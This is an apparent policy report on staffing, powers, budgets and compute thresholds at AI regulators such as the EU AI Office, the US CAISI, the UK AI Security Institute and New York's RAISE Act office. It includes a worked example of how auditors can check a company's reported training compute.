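Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and issue fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues." Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*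 that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

Much of the office does other work. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) counts 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a Commission reply to Parliament quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office's responsibilities grew in July 2026, when amendments took effect that made it the only supervisor of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

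The Scientific Panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous. The panel was legally established in August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), but its members had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

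CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie writes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the commerce secretary renamed it in 2025 and made it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The secretary did not need a new law to do this, so a later secretary could change its role just as easily.

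Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers but has had more money for hiring. DSIT, the technology department that runs it, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. A company that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating.

New York instead put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department knows how to inspect companies but will have to learn about AI models. The office can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general and can let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's.

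### Money and pay

None of these bodies sets its own budget. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, but the Commission had only proposed the posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. CAISI received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI work, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11 million and proposes $28 million for 2027. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which it considers too little. The three estimates of CAISI's current funding differ, probably because they count different things.

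The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Representative Jay Obernolte in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But the 2027 budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If CAISI relies on experts elsewhere in NIST, these cuts could reduce the help it gets even if its own funding rises.

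Pay limits make it harder for these bodies to hire experts, even when they have the budget. Most career staff in the US government could earn at most about $195,000 in 2025, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff an allowance on top of their civil service salaries, and in 2025 it advertised packages of up to about £145,000. This may be one reason why it has a chief scientist and a research director who have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The AI Office hires on the EU's general pay scales, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described its recruitment problems in 2025.

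### The threshold nobody has updated

The EU AI Act's drafters expected its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to become outdated. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend it "when necessary" to "reflect the state of the art." The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the national governments can block but not rewrite.

The threshold does seem to need attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, reports that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold growth, a threshold equal to the computation used for today's largest model will be a quarter of that used for the largest model in a year, and one sixty-fourth in three years. This is a reason to raise the threshold, but training methods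 also keep getting more efficient, which is a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or every model above a fixed level of ability.

Erben and colleagues favour covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it twice a year, partly because the AI Office could not examine many more models thoroughly. Epoch AI, a research group, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, nearly one for each of the 38 people in the safety team. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, or roughly three to eight per person at the team's current size. Counting models overstates the work somewhat, since a company can reuse much of its safety documentation for similar models. The forecasts are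 also very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecast for the year to August 2026 ranges from 25 to 2,007 models.

Using a staff shortage to justify a higher threshold may be legally difficult, because Article 51 requires the Commission to respond to technological developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission could defend 10²⁶ by pointing to the growth in training runs. But if the real problem is that the office is too small, it would be more honest to ask for a bigger budget.

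The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed the review as a priority for the year. In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the act's amendments took effect on 27 July.

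Lack of expertise does not explain this delay. The Commission had the power to act, a detailed study from outside specialists and pressure from national governments. It may have wanted to keep the rules predictable just as enforcement was starting, or been reluctant to release models from oversight. There are also good reasons to keep the lower threshold. Erben and colleagues themselves say that training computation has become a weaker guide to ability, so a higher threshold could exempt smaller but dangerous models. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but it would have to identify the model first.

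### Statute, agency or formula?

California sets its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in statute. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. New York's office probably won't be able to change its state's threshold either, because the power to make rules implementing an act does not normally include changing a number in the act.

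A formula could update the threshold without waiting for an agency or a legislature. Erben and colleagues mention setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. If one company then trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷, and a rival's model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the law even though it was no safer than before. Following the average trend among the largest models would make the formula less sensitive to one company, but it would still depend on training figures that companies often keep secret.

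Letting an agency update the number still seems the best of these methods, because an agency can consider evidence that a formula leaves out and act faster than most legislatures. The EU's experience, though only one case, suggests that lawmakers should also set a deadline. The statute could require the agency to publish a decision and its reasons every year, even if the number stays the same. Companies would object that yearly changes make planning difficult, since a training run takes months and they commit the money well before it starts. The agency could address much of that objection by announcing each change early and applying it only to models whose training begins afterwards.

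### How *Loper Bright* changes the drafting

American lawmakers have had to delegate such decisions more carefully since 2024, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* doctrine. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it rests on technical knowledge, but they do not have to accept it.

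Agencies still have some influence in court. Judges generally respect an agency's findings of fact, such as a conclusion that a model can help someone make a weapon. Where Congress has expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details, a judge checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

Suppose Congress wants a regulator to supervise the largest AI models. It could word the law in several ways.

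| Models the statute covers | Who updates the law | What a court does in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Large AI models," with no definition | The agency suggests a number | Decides for itself what "large" means |
| Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Congress | Applies the number |
| Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or another number that the agency sets each year after considering listed factors | The agency | Checks that the agency considered the factors and gave sound reasons |

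Even the last version doesn't say which operations count as training. A developer may use one large model to generate training data for another, or merge several models into one. Erben and colleagues warn that the EU's phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for training" needs clarification for this reason. Under *Chevron*, an American agency could probably have settled the question. Now a judge with no experience of training models may decide it, unless Congress has also given the agency the power to define "training." A drafter will include that power only if someone has explained that the word is likely to cause disputes.

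Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as an example when the court heard the case. She argued that Congress knows it can't foresee every gap in a law on AI and would want experts, not judges, to fill them. She is right about the gaps, because no adviser could have listed today's training methods in advance. Congress can give an agency a general power to define technical terms, but some members will not vote to give an agency that much freedom, and opponents may sue on the grounds that Congress has given away too much of its own power. Technical staff can make such gaps fewer and less damaging, but they can't eliminate them.

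The ruling governs how federal courts read federal laws. It doesn't bind New York's courts when they interpret the RAISE Act, and it has little effect on CAISI, which issues no binding rules. It would matter a great deal for the AI regulator that several bills in Congress would create.

### Permanent staff or specialists on loan?

Knowledge of AI becomes outdated quickly. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. This favours short contracts and secondments, which bring in people who have recently built or tested models. The AI Office has appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and many of the British institute's technical staff come from AI companies.

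Reviewing a threshold every six months requires someone who remembers why the agency chose the last number and which companies complained about it. Congress often loses such knowledge when fellows and interns leave. The Office of Technology Assessment's mix of permanent and temporary staff is a possible model, although nobody has tested whether it produced better advice than another mix would have. A similar mix seems sensible for AI regulators, with permanent staff responsible for decisions and people on loan kept away from cases involving their employers. However, a specialist on loan from a leading AI company may be most useful on the cases this rule would bar them from.

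### In-house tests or contractors?

Because the British institute tests models internally, its researchers can repeat a test on each new model and change the method as they learn. But good tests are expensive. The institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute benefits if governments believe this, but the reasoning is sound, because a model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one.

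A small agency will have to pay outsiders for some tests, especially those that need a biology laboratory. OTA's early trouble with contractors' reports suggests that an agency should not rely on contractors too much, and that it needs enough knowledge of its own to specify a test and recognise a bad one. This evidence comes from one office's history, not a controlled comparison.

Checking a company's figure for training computation shows how much technical knowledge an agency might need. The agency can estimate the figure from the model's size and data, or from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues recommend asking companies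 for both estimates and investigating if they differ greatly. They also report that chips usually achieve 20 to 60 percent of their maximum speed when training language models. A company that claimed 5 percent could report the same run as 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. An official could easily check the multiplication, but would need to know the usual range to recognize that 5 percent is suspicious.

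### Independence from companies and from governments

Regulators learn much of what they know about AI models from the companies they supervise. Erben and colleagues also relied partly on informal conversations with AI companies' employees, because few developers publish details of how they train their models. A body with no legal powers is in the weakest position because it needs companies to stay willing to cooperate.

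Parts of CAISI's mandate could also conflict. Besides testing American models, it is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, it would give those governments a reason to regulate it. This does not show that CAISI has softened any result, but it gives outsiders a reason to doubt its conclusions. In the terms used to explain OTA's closure, close ties to companies may make a body's work more credible, because the body knows more, but less legitimate.

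The AI Office is better placed because it has the power to demand information. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the office can still question and fine it. The office has also opened a secure channel through which employees can report violations without their employer's consent. The main argument against demanding information often is that companies will answer formal questions as narrowly as their lawyers allow, whereas engineers may speak freely in an informal meeting. The Commission seems to accept this argument, since it starts with dialogue. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years."

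Agencies may need protection from their own governments too. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests on advanced models. The letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) does not prove that anyone gave such an order. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so it seems any restriction did not cover all results. But if the government can choose which results CAISI publishes, it may show companies and Congress only the ones that suit it. A statute could require publication, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

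### Do technical staff improve regulators' decisions?

Direct evidence on AI regulators is very limited. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and New York's office has not started work. The British institute's record of tests shows that a government can assemble technical staff and get access to models, but it does not show that the institute's findings have led to better rules.

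Patent offices offer better evidence from another field. American patent examiners are mostly scientists and engineers, and they get less time for each application as they are promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents after promotion cut their time. The study suggests that expertise does much less good when people are too busy to use it. This is a warning for a safety team that may have to handle several times as many models.

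Researchers can compare patent examiners' decisions because examiners make thousands of similar ones, whereas an AI regulator makes a few large decisions, often under political pressure. A useful study of AI regulators would need several with similar powers but different amounts of technical staff, and not enough of these exist yet.

### Can an expert agency replace an expert legislature?

Governments have put their money into agencies rather than legislatures, which gives agencies an obvious advantage. Tudor and Warner calculate that Congress's own operating budget grew by only 9 percent in real terms between 1976 and 2016, while spending on executive departments other than defence grew by about 200 percent. They also quote a Senate aide working on facial recognition who asked GAO for a study. GAO needed six to eight months just to staff the project, so the aide did the research alone. A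 well-staffed AI agency could probably have answered sooner.

But Congress created OTA because it didn't want to depend on the executive branch for such answers, and lawmakers still have to write an agency's mandate. The European Commission has been able to postpone updating its threshold partly because the act requires updates only "when necessary" and sets no deadline. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the RAISE Act as first passed imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. An executive can correct a vague bill this way, but it will also use the opportunity to get the policy it prefers.

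The final act still leaves the new office some hard questions. For example, companies must report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." The office can explain in a rule what that phrase means, and legislators will then have to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

Judging an agency's work also takes knowledge. When the Polish member Piotr Müller asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models, it answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. It is much harder to say whether that is enough. The German member Axel Voss had argued that the compliance and safety units, which have 72 people between them, needed at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites another group's call for at least 160 people to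 supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A parliament with its own specialists could ask how long an evaluation takes and how many the office plans to do, then work out which estimate is more realistic.

Lawmakers also have to change the act when the agency can't or won't. The AI Act was open for amendment in 2026, but the EU's legislators did not change the threshold. The Commission had preferred to keep the subject out of its wider reforms, and nobody in the Parliament or the Council succeeded in putting it back in.

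A legislature needs fewer specialists than the agency it oversees because it doesn't have to test models or inspect companies. It needs a few people who can read the agency's reasoning, find any weak steps and suggest better wording. The office proposed in H.R. 10946 could do some of this for Congress if lawmakers asked it to.
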